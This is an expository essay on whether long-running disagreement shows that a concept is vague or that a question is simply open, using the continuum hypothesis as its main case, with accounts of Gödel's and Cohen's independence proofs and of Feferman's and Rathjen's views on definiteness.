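# Whether persistent disagreement about a concept shows vagueness or an open question

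## Four reasons a dispute over a concept can persist

When a question stays unanswered for decades although capable people keep working on it, some people conclude that a concept in it is unclear, so there is no definite answer to find. Others think the question is clear but hard. A famous example is the continuum hypothesis (CH), the claim that no infinite set is larger than the set of whole numbers and smaller than the set of real numbers. Mathematicians can neither prove nor refute CH from ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, and some people say the concept of set is too unclear to settle it. In 1976 the set theorist Donald Martin wrote that as long as nobody finds a new axiom that decides CH, "their case will continue to grow stronger", and the reply that the meaning of CH is clear "will sound more and more empty".

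*What is Absolute Undecidability?*, by the philosopher Justin Clarke-Doane, quotes the passage as a leading statement of the worry about CH, but Martin was conceding a point to the other side. In the sentences just before it, reproduced in the logician Solomon Feferman's slides *Is the Continuum Hypothesis a Definite Mathematical Problem?*, Martin admits to a "naïve and uncritical attitude toward CH". He had been treating CH as an ordinary question with an answer.

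Taken out of context, the remark suggests that if people have long tried and failed to answer a question, some concept in it is unclear. This inference is also tempting well outside set theory. In artificial intelligence, for example, researchers disagree about exactly what "alignment" and "corrigibility" mean. Roughly, an AI system is aligned if it has the aims or behaviour it ought to have, and corrigible if it accepts correction, including shutdown, from those responsible for it.

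The trouble is that an unclear concept is only one of at least four things that can keep a dispute going.

### Four explanations

A dispute over a concept can persist because the disputed statement is indeterminate. A statement is indeterminate when its meaning and the facts together leave it neither true nor false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* gives the example of someone cutting one head off a two-headed man. Learning more anatomy would not settle whether the man has been decapitated, because "decapitate" could mean "remove a head" or "make headless". Two-headed people are so rare that nobody has had to choose between these meanings. The statement that he was decapitated therefore seems to be indeterminate, and two people could argue about it for the rest of their lives, even if they consulted a dictionary.

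A cook and a botanist may argue about whether a tomato is a fruit. *Open Texture and Analyticity* (Shapiro and Roberts, 2019) points out that it makes sense to group tomatoes with lettuce for recipes and with oranges for biology. If "fruit" has a kitchen meaning and a botanical one, both people are right, and the argument lasts only because neither has noticed that the other is using the word differently. A word with several distinct meanings is ambiguous. Linguists usually call a word polysemous when its meanings are closely related, as with "fruit", though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ambiguity* (2011) treats polysemy as just ambiguity with tightly related meanings.

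A dispute can also persist because the available evidence doesn't settle it. A family may quarrel for thirty years over which of two identical twins committed a murder, even though nobody in the family is confused about the word "murderer". One of the twins did it, but the evidence fits both equally well. Cases like this can become solvable when a new kind of evidence turns up. Once detectives learned that identical twins have different fingerprints, they could solve some murder cases that had been stuck. Such a question is open in the sense that its meaning fixes an answer nobody has found yet.

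The last reason is that people may disagree about values. Suppose a town council that gives grants to sports clubs receives an application from a chess club. The councillors know exactly what happens at a chess club. They also know that some people use "sport" for any organised contest and others only for contests of bodily skill, so pointing out the two uses wouldn't settle the dispute. They disagree about what deserves public money, and they argue about the word "sport" because it is in the rules. The philosopher W. B. Gallie used the term "essentially contested" for evaluative concepts whose proper use people dispute without end, with respectable arguments on each side. Something similar could happen in mathematics. Clarke-Doane allows that two set theorists who turned out to use different concepts of set might still have a genuine disagreement about which concept is best for various purposes.

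### Vagueness, ambiguity and open texture

People who conclude from long disagreement that a concept is unclear often call it "vague". In philosophy, the word has a narrower meaning. A term is vague to the extent that it has borderline cases, as "bald" does: some men are clearly bald, some clearly aren't, and for others neither verdict seems right. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, psychologists found in 1978 that people disagree about borderline cases, such as whether an elevator is a vehicle, and that the same person may answer inconsistently. Sometimes the uncertainty is about a cut-off on a single scale, such as height for "tall". With a word like "intelligent", speakers can also disagree about which features count and how much each should matter.

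Not every borderline case makes a statement indeterminate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a mother who cannot tell by looking whether her son is obese. She calculates his body mass index, and if that is inconclusive she consults a chart of weight for height. At each stage the boy is a borderline case relative to the methods she has tried so far, and a better method may settle the matter. He is an absolute borderline case only if no possible method would. In the relative case the question is complete and the means of answering it are not; in the absolute case the gap is in the question. This is close to the whole problem of reading persistent disagreement, because the mother cannot see from her failures so far which situation she is in. (Some philosophers go further and say that vagueness is always ignorance of a sharp boundary.)

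Vagueness and ambiguity differ in what a speaker can do about them. "Child" can mean "offspring" or "immature offspring", and a speaker can clear up confusion between the two by saying which he meant. But "immature offspring" is itself vague, and he can't remove that vagueness by saying what he meant. He may have good reasons to count everyone under eighteen as a child, but he is then proposing a new, sharper use rather than discovering where childhood already ended. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science classes vagueness as a form of ambiguity in which the candidate meanings lie very close together ("taller than 185 cm", "taller than 186 cm"), but this difference in what a speaker can do remains under either classification.

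Open texture, a term the philosopher Friedrich Waismann used in 1945, is easy to confuse with vagueness. Shapiro and Roberts say a predicate has open texture if there could be an object for which neither the predicate's established use nor the non-linguistic facts determine whether it applies. Waismann's first example was an animal in the next room that is clearly a cat, but then grows to a gigantic size or comes back to life after dying. Past use of "cat" took for granted that such things don't happen, so it doesn't determine whether the animal is still a cat or a member of some new species. Waismann thought more accurate rules could remedy vagueness, such as calling a man tall if he is at least 1.835 metres, but not open texture, because nobody can list the surprises in advance.

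Philosophers disagree about how sharp this contrast is. Hanoch Ben-Yami objects that Waismann confuses points about meaning with points about knowledge and wrongly treats open texture as the mere possibility of vagueness. Shapiro (2025), in *Semantic indeterminacy, concept sharpening, and set theories*, concedes that the definition just given may not exclude ordinary borderline cases. He instead distinguishes the two by how they arise: cases of open texture typically appear unexpectedly, in thought experiments or new contexts, whereas the borderline cases of "bald" are familiar to everyone.

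CH shows why indeterminacy should be distinguished from vagueness. As Clarke-Doane notes, the properties that CH mentions may have no borderline cases, and CH could still be indeterminate. Feferman drew a comparison with fiction in an online discussion of whether CH is a definite problem. Many things are true in *Hamlet* and many are false, but the story leaves others undetermined. For example, "has blood group O" is a precise property, but the play doesn't settle whether Hamlet has it. If mathematicians' concept of set is incomplete in a similar way, then CH may have no truth value even though every word in it is precise.

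The word "undecidable" also causes confusion because it has two meanings. A statement is undecidable, or independent, when one can neither prove nor refute it from a given set of axioms, as with CH and ZFC. A class of yes-or-no questions is algorithmically undecidable when no single program answers every question in the class correctly, even if each has a definite answer.

Neither sense means that a statement lacks a truth value, but that conclusion is easy to draw. For example, a popular Nautilus article about the independence results for CH is titled *How a Hypothesis Can Be Neither True Nor False*. In *The Continuum Hypothesis, Part I*, Woodin (2001) says that mathematicians have since solved some of the problems that the usual axioms leave unsolvable, and then asks what "solved" could mean in such a case.

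### Why a long dispute fits all four

Each explanation gives a different reason for the dispute to last. If the statement is indeterminate, there is no decisive evidence to find. If the word has several meanings, each party is saying something true and has no reason to give way when the other denies it. If the answer is unknown, the dispute lasts until somebody finds it, which may take centuries. If the parties differ in their values, they can know all the facts and still disagree. A dispute that has lasted fifty years is therefore what we would expect under any of the four explanations.

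Persistent disagreement may be more likely if a question is indeterminate than if it is clear but unanswered. Martin said that the case for indeterminacy would grow over time, and some arithmetic shows how he is right. Suppose a clear question of a certain difficulty has a fixed chance h of being answered in any given year. The chance that it is still unanswered after t years is then (1 − h)^t. For an indeterminate question, that chance is 1, ignoring the possibility that people settle it by decree. By Bayes' rule, fifty years without an answer therefore multiply the odds of "indeterminate" against "clear but unknown" by 1/(1 − h)^50. If h is 5%, this factor is about 13, which should change some minds. If h is 1%, it is about 1.7, and if h is 0.1%, it is about 1.05, which barely changes the odds.

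The conclusion therefore depends on h, and the length of the dispute is a poor guide to h. Nobody has a good way to estimate how long a hard question should take when no comparable question has been answered. There is also a selection effect, because the easier clear questions have already been settled and those still in dispute are mostly the slow ones. Each further decade without an answer should therefore change our view less than the decade before it.

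A large factor wouldn't establish indeterminacy either. The cook and the botanist could also disagree for fifty years, and so could the councillors. Long failure to settle a dispute may count against "clear but unknown", but it barely helps distinguish the other three explanations.

The number of experts on each side of a dispute also can't settle what a concept determines, because it reflects too many accidents of careers and departments. Clarke-Doane considers the set theorist Matthew Foreman, who defends axioms from which CH follows. Most experts may remain unconvinced because the axioms are wrong or because there is no fact about which axioms are right, but they may also remain unconvinced because Foreman has had very few graduate students or because his approach is especially hard to understand. In a slightly different world the experts might have agreed with him, and it is hard to believe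 that CH would be determinate in that world and indeterminate in ours.

Feferman doubted that CH is a definite problem, partly because attempts to settle it had failed. In *Is CH a definite mathematical problem?* (1997), he describes this doubt as a "gut feeling" based on both history and philosophy, but more on philosophy. He rejected the idea that the infinite totalities CH is about exist independently of us. Whether or not he was right, that argument is about what could make CH true, and it was available as soon as the hypothesis was stated.

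### Several explanations at once

Real disputes often have more than one cause, and the causes can change with time. One example is "mother", which Shapiro and Roberts take from Simon Blackburn's *Oxford Dictionary of Philosophy*. For most of history, people could usually assume that the same woman produced the egg, carried the foetus and reared the baby. Adoption was an exception, but people could still apply the word. Technology then made it possible to divide these roles more widely among different women. Blackburn thinks it fruitless to ask which of them is the "real" mother, since the word's meaning does not settle the new cases. At that stage, the dispute persists because of indeterminacy, in the form of open texture.

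A dispute that starts from a gap in a word's meaning can become a different kind of dispute. Shapiro and Roberts list three things a community can do about such a gap: decide the new cases one way or the other, let the word become polysemous, or coin new terms such as "gestational mother". If "mother" becomes polysemous, later speakers can talk past one another by using different senses, which earlier speakers couldn't do. Or suppose two of the women go to court over the baby. They may agree about the biology and the vocabulary and still both want to be called the mother, because the relevant statute gives the mother rights. Their dispute is then about values, and the gap in the word's meaning explains only how it started.

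One such mixture came before the courts in *Smith v. United States*, where the question was whether someone who offers a gun in exchange for drugs is "using a firearm" in committing a crime. Perhaps "use" has a narrow meaning (use as a weapon) and a wide one. Or perhaps it has a single general meaning that covers both kinds of use, as "aunt" covers a mother's sister and a father's sister without being ambiguous. A judge might also prefer one reading because of what they think the penalty is for, whatever linguists say about the verb.

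Something like this may be true of "set" too. Shapiro describes three scenarios for a notion of this kind. There may have been one coherent notion all along, and the task is to find out what it contains. There may be several coherent notions under one word. Or the old notion may have been unsettled, with no clear candidates for what it meant, so that mathematicians can sharpen it in incompatible ways and have to choose by asking what they want a theory of sets to do. Shapiro tentatively favours the view that the notion is, or at least was, unsettled. He rightly leaves aside the truth value of CH, since even a single coherent notion of set might leave CH open or indeterminate.

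Each explanation calls for a different response. The cook and the botanist need to say what they mean, the family of the twins needs a better laboratory, and the councillors need to discuss money rather than chess. For an absolute borderline case, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recommends that both sides give up their opinions, since neither has a right to one. People who need an answer for practical purposes can draw a line and admit that they drew it.

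Mistaking an open question for a vague one can lead people to stop looking for the answer. One can locate a snake's tail by tracing down from the end of the rib cage, even though "Where does the tail of a snake begin?" sounds like a question with no answer. The same encyclopedia reports that many physicists stopped asking whether heat is the absence of cold or cold the absence of heat after Ernst Mach ridiculed the question as indeterminate. Someone who makes the opposite mistake, and takes "how many grains make a heap?" for an open question, can spend a lifetime counting grains without settling it.

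## Independence proofs and the argument that the continuum hypothesis is indefinite

People who think the continuum hypothesis (CH) has no answer usually begin with two theorems. Kurt Gödel showed in 1938 that CH cannot be refuted from ZFC, and Paul Cohen showed in 1963 that it cannot be proved from ZFC either. Both results assume that ZFC is consistent, meaning that no contradiction can be derived from it. Seeing how the proofs work helps to avoid reading too much into these theorems, which is easy to do.

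### Comparing infinite sets

In the 1870s Georg Cantor compared the sizes of infinite sets by pairing their members. Two sets have the same size if their members can be paired one to one with none left over in either set. A host can check in the same way whether he has as many chairs as guests, without counting either, by asking everyone to sit down and looking for empty chairs or people left standing. By this standard there are as many even numbers as whole numbers, since 0 can be paired with 0, 1 with 2, 2 with 4 and so on. A set is countable if it is finite or the same size as the set of whole numbers.

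Cantor found that the set of real numbers is not countable. The proof is easiest to see with sets of whole numbers, because there are exactly as many of those as there are real numbers. Suppose S₀, S₁, S₂ and so on is a numbered list of sets of whole numbers. Let D be the set of every whole number n that does not belong to Sₙ. Then D differs from S₀ over the number 0, from S₁ over the number 1, and from every other Sₙ over the number n. So D is not on the list, and no list can contain every set of whole numbers.

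Infinite sets therefore come in at least two sizes. CH is the claim that no size lies between these two. Cantor believed this but could not prove it. David Hilbert put the problem first on his 1900 list of unsolved problems.

The independence proofs use another form of CH, stated in terms of ordinals, which are positions in a queue that continues past the finite positions. The first infinite position, ω, comes after all the finite positions 0, 1, 2 and so on, and ω + 1 comes next. Some infinite positions are countable, meaning that only countably many positions come before them. Set theorists write ℵ₀ (aleph-nought) for the size of the set of whole numbers, ℵ₁ for the next size up, which is the size of the set of all countable positions, and ℵ₂ for the size after that. CH is the claim that there are exactly ℵ₁ real numbers, and it is false if there are ℵ₂ or more.

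### Axioms and models

ZFC is a list of axioms, or basic statements, about sets. According to one axiom, sets with the same members are identical. According to another, every set has a power set, which is the set of all its subsets. The "C" stands for the axiom of choice, according to which any collection of non-empty sets has a function that picks one member from each. Mathematicians can derive almost all of ordinary mathematics from these axioms.

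A model of some axioms is a collection of objects, with relations among them, in which all the axioms are true. For example, the axioms of order are that of any two different things, one comes before the other, and that if a comes before b and b before c, then a comes before c. The whole numbers are a model of these axioms, and so are the fractions. The statement "Between any two different things there is a third" is true of the fractions but false of the whole numbers. Anything one can prove from a set of axioms is true in all their models, so nobody can prove or refute this statement from the axioms of order.

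The axioms of order leave some statements undecided, which troubles nobody because nobody meant them to describe one particular order. Gödel proved in 1931 that any reasonable list of axioms for the whole numbers also leaves some statements about them undecided. But most people still think those statements are true or false, because they think they know which structure the statements are about. Much of the dispute over the continuum hypothesis is about whether set theory is like order or like arithmetic in this respect.

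A model of ZFC has a collection of objects and a relation that serves as "is a member of". A model in which CH is true would show that nobody can refute CH from ZFC, and a model in which CH is false would show that nobody can prove it from ZFC.

### Gödel's constructible universe

The power set axiom guarantees that every set has a set of all its subsets, but ZFC leaves open much about which subsets there are. Gödel let in as few as he could, starting from nothing and building sets in stages, one for each ordinal. Each new stage adds exactly those collections of existing objects that can be defined by a formula about those objects. At an ordinal like ω, which has no ordinal immediately before it, the stage gathers everything built so far. The constructible universe, L, contains everything built at any stage. Rathjen (2019), in *The scope of Feferman's semi-intuitionistic set theories and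 his second conjecture*, traces the idea to a "proof" of CH that Hilbert sketched in 1925, which depended on considering how each function is generated.

Gödel first had to check that L is a model of ZFC. The axiom of choice holds in L, for example, because everything in L has a definition. One can order the definitions and pick from each nonempty set the member whose definition comes first.

CH is true in L because each early stage contains few objects and sets of whole numbers appear early. A stage at a countable position contains only countably many objects, since there are only countably many formulas and each can mention only finitely many earlier objects.

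Every set of whole numbers in L appears at a countable position. The proof starts with such a set, x, that is present at some enormous stage. That stage has a countable part that contains x and every whole number, and in which the same formulas are true as in the whole stage. This part has gaps, because most of the stage's objects are missing. We can close the gaps by treating each remaining object as the set of just its remaining members. Gödel showed that the result is again a stage of L. It has only countably many objects, so its position is countable. Closing the gaps doesn't change the whole numbers, so it doesn't change x either, and x is therefore present at that countable stage.

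There are ℵ₁ countable positions, each with countably many objects, so L contains at most ℵ₁ sets of whole numbers. Cantor's argument rules out a smaller number, so L contains exactly ℵ₁ of them, and CH is true in L.

This doesn't show that CH is true. CH is true in L because L contains so few sets of whole numbers, and not many set theorists believe that L contains every set.

### Cohen's forcing

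Cohen had to do the opposite, and add sets of whole numbers to a model until there were too many for CH to hold. He started with a countable model M of ZFC. Although M is countable, it contains sets that are uncountable in M. A set is uncountable in M if M contains no list of the set's members, even if such a list exists outside M. More generally, the size of a set in a model depends on which lists and pairings the model contains.

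Cohen wanted a table with ℵ₂ rows, a column for each whole number, and a 0 or a 1 in each cell. Each row describes a set of whole numbers, namely the columns where the row has a 1. The rows all had to be different from one another, and none could be in M. M can't contain such a table, but it contains every fragment that fills in finitely many cells and leaves the rest blank. Set theorists call these fragments conditions.

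One then chooses longer and longer conditions that together make up a complete table, G. They must meet every demand that one can state in M and can still meet whichever cells are already full. One such demand is that rows 5 and 17 differ somewhere. Any condition leaves nearly all of both rows blank, so one can always put a 0 in one row and a 1 in the same column of the other. There is also a demand, for each set x of whole numbers in M, that row 5 differ from x. Since M is countable, there are only countably many demands, and one can meet them one at a time. The rows of the finished table then differ from one another and from every set in M.

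A model of ZFC that contains the table must also contain many other sets built from it, so Cohen extended M to M[G], which contains everything that can be built from M and G together. For each object in M[G], M already contains a name, which is a recipe for building the object from G. A condition forces a statement about M[G] if the statement is true for every suitable table that extends the condition. Cohen discovered that this relation can be defined inside M without knowing G, and that each statement true in M[G] is forced by some condition in G. He used these two facts to show that ZFC holds in M[G] because it holds in M.

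M[G] has a new set of whole numbers for each of the table's ℵ₂ rows, but this alone does not make CH false in M[G], because the sense in which there are ℵ₂ rows is that of M. M[G] contains objects that M lacks, and one of them might be a one-to-one pairing between the rows and a set of size ℵ₁. In that case the old ℵ₂ would have "collapsed" to ℵ₁, the table would have only ℵ₁ rows in M[G], and CH might be true there.

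To rule this out, we show that any uncountable collection of conditions contains two that don't conflict, where two conditions conflict if they fill some cell differently. Uncountably many conditions in the collection fill in the same number of cells. A theorem about finite sets then gives uncountably many of these, any two of which share exactly the same finite block of cells. That block can be filled in only finitely many ways, so two of these conditions fill it the same way and therefore don't conflict.

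Suppose M[G] contains a function f from a set of size ℵ₁ to the ℵ₂ rows. Nobody can compute f inside M, but for each input M contains a list of the values that some condition forces f to take. Conditions that force different values for the same input conflict, so each list is countable. With ℵ₁ inputs and countably many candidates for each, f has at most ℵ₁ possible values, so it misses some of the ℵ₂ rows. M[G] therefore contains no pairing between the rows and a set of size ℵ₁, and the same reasoning shows that M's ℵ₁ stays uncountable in M[G]. So M[G] has at least ℵ₂ sets of whole numbers, and CH is false in it.

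Cohen's method can make the number of real numbers ℵ₂, ℵ₃, ℵ₁₇ or almost any other size, except those that ZFC rules out.

### Why large cardinals do not help

Gödel thought that the concept of set suggests axioms beyond those of ZFC. The ones he had in mind, called large cardinal axioms, assert that certain enormous sets exist. One of them asserts that there is an inaccessible cardinal, which is an uncountable size κ that one cannot reach by taking power sets of smaller sets or by combining fewer than κ smaller sets. Such axioms settle some statements that ZFC leaves open, including statements about whole numbers. For instance, if there is an inaccessible cardinal, then ZFC is consistent. It was therefore reasonable to hope that a large cardinal axiom would settle CH.

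In 1967 Azriel Levy and Robert Solovay showed why assuming that large cardinals exist would not settle the continuum hypothesis. Their argument is easiest to follow for a measurable cardinal, which is far larger than the first inaccessible cardinal. A cardinal κ is measurable if its subsets can be sorted into "large" and "small" so that every single-element set is small, for every subset either it or its complement is large but not both, and any collection of fewer than κ large sets has a large intersection.

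If M contains a measurable cardinal κ and we apply Cohen's forcing, M[G] may contain new subsets of κ that the old sorting doesn't cover. Let X be one of them. For each condition, M contains the set of points that the condition forces into X and the set of points that it forces out. There are only ℵ₂ conditions, far fewer than κ, so there are fewer than κ of these sets. Each is either large or has a large complement. The intersection of these large sets and large complements is a large set D, and no condition treats any two points of D differently. So X contains either all of D or none of it. We can call X large in the first case and small in the second, and check that the new sorting has the required properties.

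κ is therefore still measurable in M[G], where CH is false. A different forcing, which also needs few conditions compared with κ, makes CH true and does equally little harm to κ. As Rathjen states the general result, CH is independent of all the large cardinal axioms that anyone has considered so far, provided those axioms are consistent. Feferman said that this "apparently blocks a vast mass of proposed solutions".

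### Feferman's argument

Gödel took independence to mean that ZFC needs more axioms. Feferman concluded that CH is "inherently vague" and that no new axiom will settle it convincingly. His argument, put together from several places, is roughly as follows.

- Nobody has ever settled CH in a way that the experts accept.
- ZFC doesn't decide CH, and neither do the large cardinal axioms.
- No totality of all sets of whole numbers exists independently of us, so only our concept of an arbitrary set of whole numbers could give CH a truth value.
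- That concept does not settle CH, and nobody can sharpen it enough to settle CH without changing the subject.
- Therefore CH is not a definite problem.

The conclusion that the continuum hypothesis (CH) is indefinite follows from the two claims about what could settle it, without any premise about the history. The argument uses the failed attempts to settle CH and the independence theorems as evidence that our concept of an arbitrary set doesn't settle it.

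On 24 November 1997, Feferman replied to the set theorist John Steel, who had pointed to proposed axioms that make CH false. In this reply, *Where stands CH?*, Feferman (1997) said he hadn't heard the experts announce that CH was settled, as they had with Fermat's Last Theorem. He admitted that he had no precise definition of "inherently vague" and was only reporting a gut feeling. The next day, in the posting where he based this feeling mainly on philosophy, he also asked whether anyone worked on CH the way people work on the Riemann hypothesis. His impression, as an outsider, was that set theorists instead studied how CH relates to other statements. In a later piece that Silver (2008) quotes at length in *CH and mathematics*, Feferman added that the Clay Mathematics Institute left CH off its list of seven million-dollar problems in 2000, although Hilbert had put it first on his own list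 a century earlier.

These signs add very little to the independence theorems. The proof of Fermat's theorem uses axioms that mathematicians already accept, so other mathematicians could check it and celebrate. Gödel and Cohen showed that no such proof exists for or against CH, unless ZFC is inconsistent. Trying to settle CH directly would therefore be pointless, and a prize committee would have no agreed way to recognise a winner. This would be true even if CH had a definite answer that mathematicians could prove only with a new axiom.

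The philosophical part of the argument also addresses people who reject a separate realm of sets but still think that the continuum is real because science can't do without it. The philosophers W. V. Quine and Hilary Putnam defended mathematics in this way. Feferman (1997), in *Significance of work on Goedel's program*, replied that logicians can carry out the mathematics needed for accepted scientific applications in systems that prove no more about whole numbers than the standard axioms of arithmetic do. So science, at least for now, doesn't support the existence of a totality of all sets of whole numbers. He allowed that future applications might need more.

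In the piece that Silver quotes, Feferman explains that a problem is inherently vague if every reasonable way of sharpening its key notions violates what they are supposed to be about. For example, suppose "set of whole numbers" is taken to mean "constructible set of whole numbers", that is, one belonging to L. The notion is then much sharper, and CH is true under it by Gödel's proof. But an arbitrary set was supposed to be one that needn't have a definition of any kind, and the proposal abandons that idea.

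This objection is convincing against one kind of sharpening, but it doesn't show that every kind must fail. An axiom that lets in more sets of whole numbers, rather than fewer, wouldn't obviously conflict with the idea of an arbitrary set. Feferman seems to have known this, because he wrote that the word "inherently" expressed his *expectation* that nothing more anyone could say would pin the notion down. His premise therefore includes a prediction that future attempts will fail, and past failures are part of the evidence for it. By 2011, Feferman gave the impossibility of sharpening as his reason and listed the rest as "circumstantial evidence", in a passage reproduced in *Indefiniteness in semi-intuitionistic set theories* (Rathjen 2018).

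### Which part of CH is supposed to be indefinite?

The philosopher Neil Tennant thought that the position could not be stated coherently. In *Feferman on inherent vagueness of CH* (1997), he pointed out that CH contains only logical vocabulary and the language of membership. Feferman accepted that many other sentences made from the same vocabulary have a definite sense, so Tennant asked why combining these expressions in one particular grammatical way should produce vagueness. He also asked why CH should be any worse off than Goldbach's conjecture (that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes), which was unsettled too.

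The logician Torkel Franzen answered in *more on the "vagueness" of CH* (1997) that the range of "every" and "there is" in CH is indefinite. Goldbach's conjecture is about every whole number, and we have a firm idea of what the whole numbers are. CH is about every set of real numbers and every mapping between such sets. Feferman made the same point by comparing "all subsets" of the whole numbers with "all bald men" and "all stars in the universe". Each word in the last phrase may be clear enough for most purposes, but the question of how many such stars there are can still lack an answer if it isn't settled what belongs to the universe. This seems a good answer to Tennant, though it works only for someone who already thinks that the sets of real numbers are less definite than the whole numbers.

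Franzen preferred the phrase "essentially indefinite", and Feferman was happy to accept it. *Further comments on CH and "inherent vagueness"* (Franzen 1997) defines CH as essentially indefinite if nothing in our understanding of sets settles it and there is no further fact of the matter beyond that understanding. The independence theorems show that the principles we have written down don't settle CH, which is some evidence for the first condition. They have no bearing on the second, since someone who believes that sets exist independently of us can accept Gödel's and Cohen's proofs and conclude only that our axioms are incomplete.

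Feferman did not think that independence made CH indefinite. In a postscript to his December posting, he remarked that if ZFC had settled CH, CH "would not have become more definite thereby", and he said the same of many results about the continuum that ZFC *does* settle. The comparison with *Hamlet* offers one way to understand this. The play settles that Hamlet has a mother, but it doesn't follow that the play describes a definite man. On this view, Gödel and Cohen exposed an indefiniteness that was already there and that a proof of CH would have hidden.

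That makes it harder to say what could count against the view. Franzen wrote that any convincing argument settling CH would show that it hadn't been essentially indefinite. If so, continued failure to settle it is at least some evidence for indefiniteness, because success would have been evidence against it. But if even a proof from ZFC would have left CH as indefinite as before, it is hard to see why the lack of a proof should be much evidence for indefiniteness.

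### Martin's conditional

Martin remarked in 1976 that the case for the concept being unclear grows stronger the longer nobody finds a new axiom that decides CH. This is a different kind of argument, because it relies on evidence that builds up over time and needs no view about whether sets exist independently of us. Set theorists have long had several axioms that decide CH, such as "Every set belongs to L", which makes CH true, so Martin must have meant an axiom that people have good reason to accept.

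Nor did he hold that CH was unclear, since in 1976 he still took it to have an answer. His later position is more guarded. Martin (2018), in *Completeness or Incompleteness of Basic Mathematical Concepts*, reports that Feferman is sure CH has no truth value, that Gödel is sure it has one, and that he himself regards the matter as open. (Rathjen nevertheless lists him among those who think of the universe of sets as a definite totality.)

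By then Martin had a reason for doubt that doesn't depend on how long CH has gone unresolved. He thinks the concept of the sets of sets of whole numbers is categorical, which means that any two structures fitting it would have the same form. If at least one structure fits it, CH is true in all such structures or false in all of them, and so has a truth value. But Martin doesn't think we know that any structure fits the concept, so he concludes that we don't know whether CH has a truth value. This conclusion is weaker than Feferman's and easier to defend, because it doesn't require showing that the concept can't be sharpened.

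### A formal test of definiteness

Feferman eventually proposed a formal test of whether a statement is definite. He took a definite statement to be one that is true or false, so if φ is definite, "φ or not φ" should hold. Classical logic alone can't provide the test, because "φ or not φ" holds automatically for every statement. It doesn't in intuitionistic logic, where, roughly speaking, one may assert "A or B" only if one can establish A or can establish B. Feferman therefore proposed using classical logic for whatever one already takes to be definite and intuitionistic logic for everything else, then checking whether "φ or not φ" still follows from the axioms.

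In set theory, he took each set to be a definite totality but the universe of all sets to be unfinished. He therefore applied classical logic to statements whose quantifiers are bounded, meaning they range only over the members of given sets, and intuitionistic logic to statements about all sets.

Feferman chose to test CH in a theory that Rathjen calls T. Several of its axioms are familiar from ZFC, including those for forming pairs and unions and for separating out the members of a set that satisfy a bounded formula. T also includes a strong form of the axiom of choice and Markov's principle, which states that if it is absurd that no set has a property expressible by a bounded formula, then some set has it. Instead of the power set axiom, T has an axiom stating that the real numbers form a set. Someone who accepts T therefore regards the real numbers, but not the sets of real numbers, as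 a finished totality. Émile Borel and some other analysts held a similar position in the 1920s. T is fairly strong, since every theorem of classical second-order arithmetic, the standard theory of whole numbers and sets of whole numbers, is derivable in it. Everything derivable in T is also derivable in ZFC.

CH is a statement about all sets of real numbers, so its quantifiers are unbounded in T. Feferman conjectured that one cannot derive "CH or not CH" in T, and Rathjen proved the conjecture.

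Gödel's and Cohen's independence results don't by themselves show that "CH or not CH" cannot be derived in T. In many intuitionistic theories, one can derive "A or B" only if one can derive A or derive B, and nobody can derive CH or its negation in T. But T lacks this property because it uses classical logic for part of its subject matter. For example, projective determinacy is the statement that in certain infinite two-player games, one player always has a winning strategy. ZFC cannot prove it, if ZFC is consistent, and set theorists don't expect ZFC to refute it. Yet Rathjen reports that one can derive "projective determinacy holds or it does not" in T. So the test does not simply count every independent statement as indefinite.

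Rathjen's proof starts from a supposed derivation of "CH or not CH" in T. He shows how to turn the derivation into a procedure that runs inside universes built like L, except that the definitions at each stage may also mention some fixed set A. The procedure takes the universe's set of real numbers as input and returns 0 if CH holds there or 1 if it fails, together with a kind of justification. Because the procedure depends only on the derivation, the same procedure has to be right in every such universe.

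He then builds two universes in which the procedure must behave identically, even though CH is false in one and true in the other. For the first, he uses Cohen's forcing to get a model with ℵ₂ real numbers, codes all of them into a set C of ordinals, and takes C as the fixed set. The resulting universe has the same real numbers as that model, and CH is false in it, so the procedure returns 1. The procedure uses only the part of this universe up to some stage ρ.

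For the second universe, Rathjen extends the model by another forcing, which adds no real numbers but collapses the old ℵ₂ to ℵ₁. Cohen had to prevent this collapse, but here it makes CH true, because the real numbers are the same and there are now only ℵ₁ of them. Rathjen codes the new pairings into a set E of ordinals that all lie beyond ρ, and takes C and E together as the fixed set. The second universe has the same real numbers as the first and is built in the same way up to stage ρ, so the procedure gets the same input, goes through the same steps and returns 1 again, when it should return 0. The procedure therefore cannot exist, and neither can the derivation.

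### What the test depends on

The theorem gives Feferman limited support. It shows that someone can treat the real numbers as a finished totality, and reason classically about them, without being committed to CH having a definite answer. Feferman could have been wrong about that. Rathjen also shows that the result still holds if one adds projective determinacy to T as an axiom, assuming that ZFC with projective determinacy is consistent.

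But the result is about T, and T has no power set axiom because Feferman doubted that the sets of real numbers are a definite totality. If one adds the axiom that every set has a power set, then the sets of real numbers form a set, CH becomes a bounded statement, and "CH or not CH" follows immediately. So the theorem gives someone who thinks power sets are definite no reason to doubt that CH is definite. Rathjen offers the proof as new evidence and leaves readers to draw their own conclusions about CH.

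The theorem shows only that T does not derive "CH or not CH". No one could strengthen it into a derivation, in T, that CH is neither true nor false, because in intuitionistic logic the denial of "φ or not φ" implies both "not φ" and "not not φ", which is a contradiction. Tennant noted in 1997 that an intuitionist can decline to say that CH has a truth value but can't consistently say that it lacks one.

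Peter Koellner and Hugh Woodin have applied the method to other statements, and Rathjen reports two of their results. The first is that if one drops T's axiom about the real numbers, one cannot derive "there is a real number outside L, or there is not", even with a stronger axiom of choice.

Their second result concerns T itself, again with the stronger axiom of choice, and the statement that the universe L(ℝ) contains a well-ordering of the real numbers. L(ℝ) is built like L but starts from all the real numbers, and a well-ordering arranges them in a queue like that of the ordinals. Koellner and Woodin showed that the statement fails Feferman's test, assuming that ZFC is consistent with infinitely many Woodin cardinals, a kind of large cardinal. Rathjen remarks that modern descriptive set theorists, who specialize in definable sets of real numbers, nevertheless consider the statement false.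 Either these specialists are wrong to think they know the answer, or a statement can fail the test and still have a known answer.

One clearer case of the second kind is the statement that, given any two well-orderings of sets of whole numbers, one matches the other or an initial part of it. This is a theorem of ordinary mathematics, but Rathjen shows that it also fails the test relative to the weaker theory without the axiom about the real numbers. It can be proved once that axiom is added.

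## Arguments that the continuum hypothesis is still an open problem

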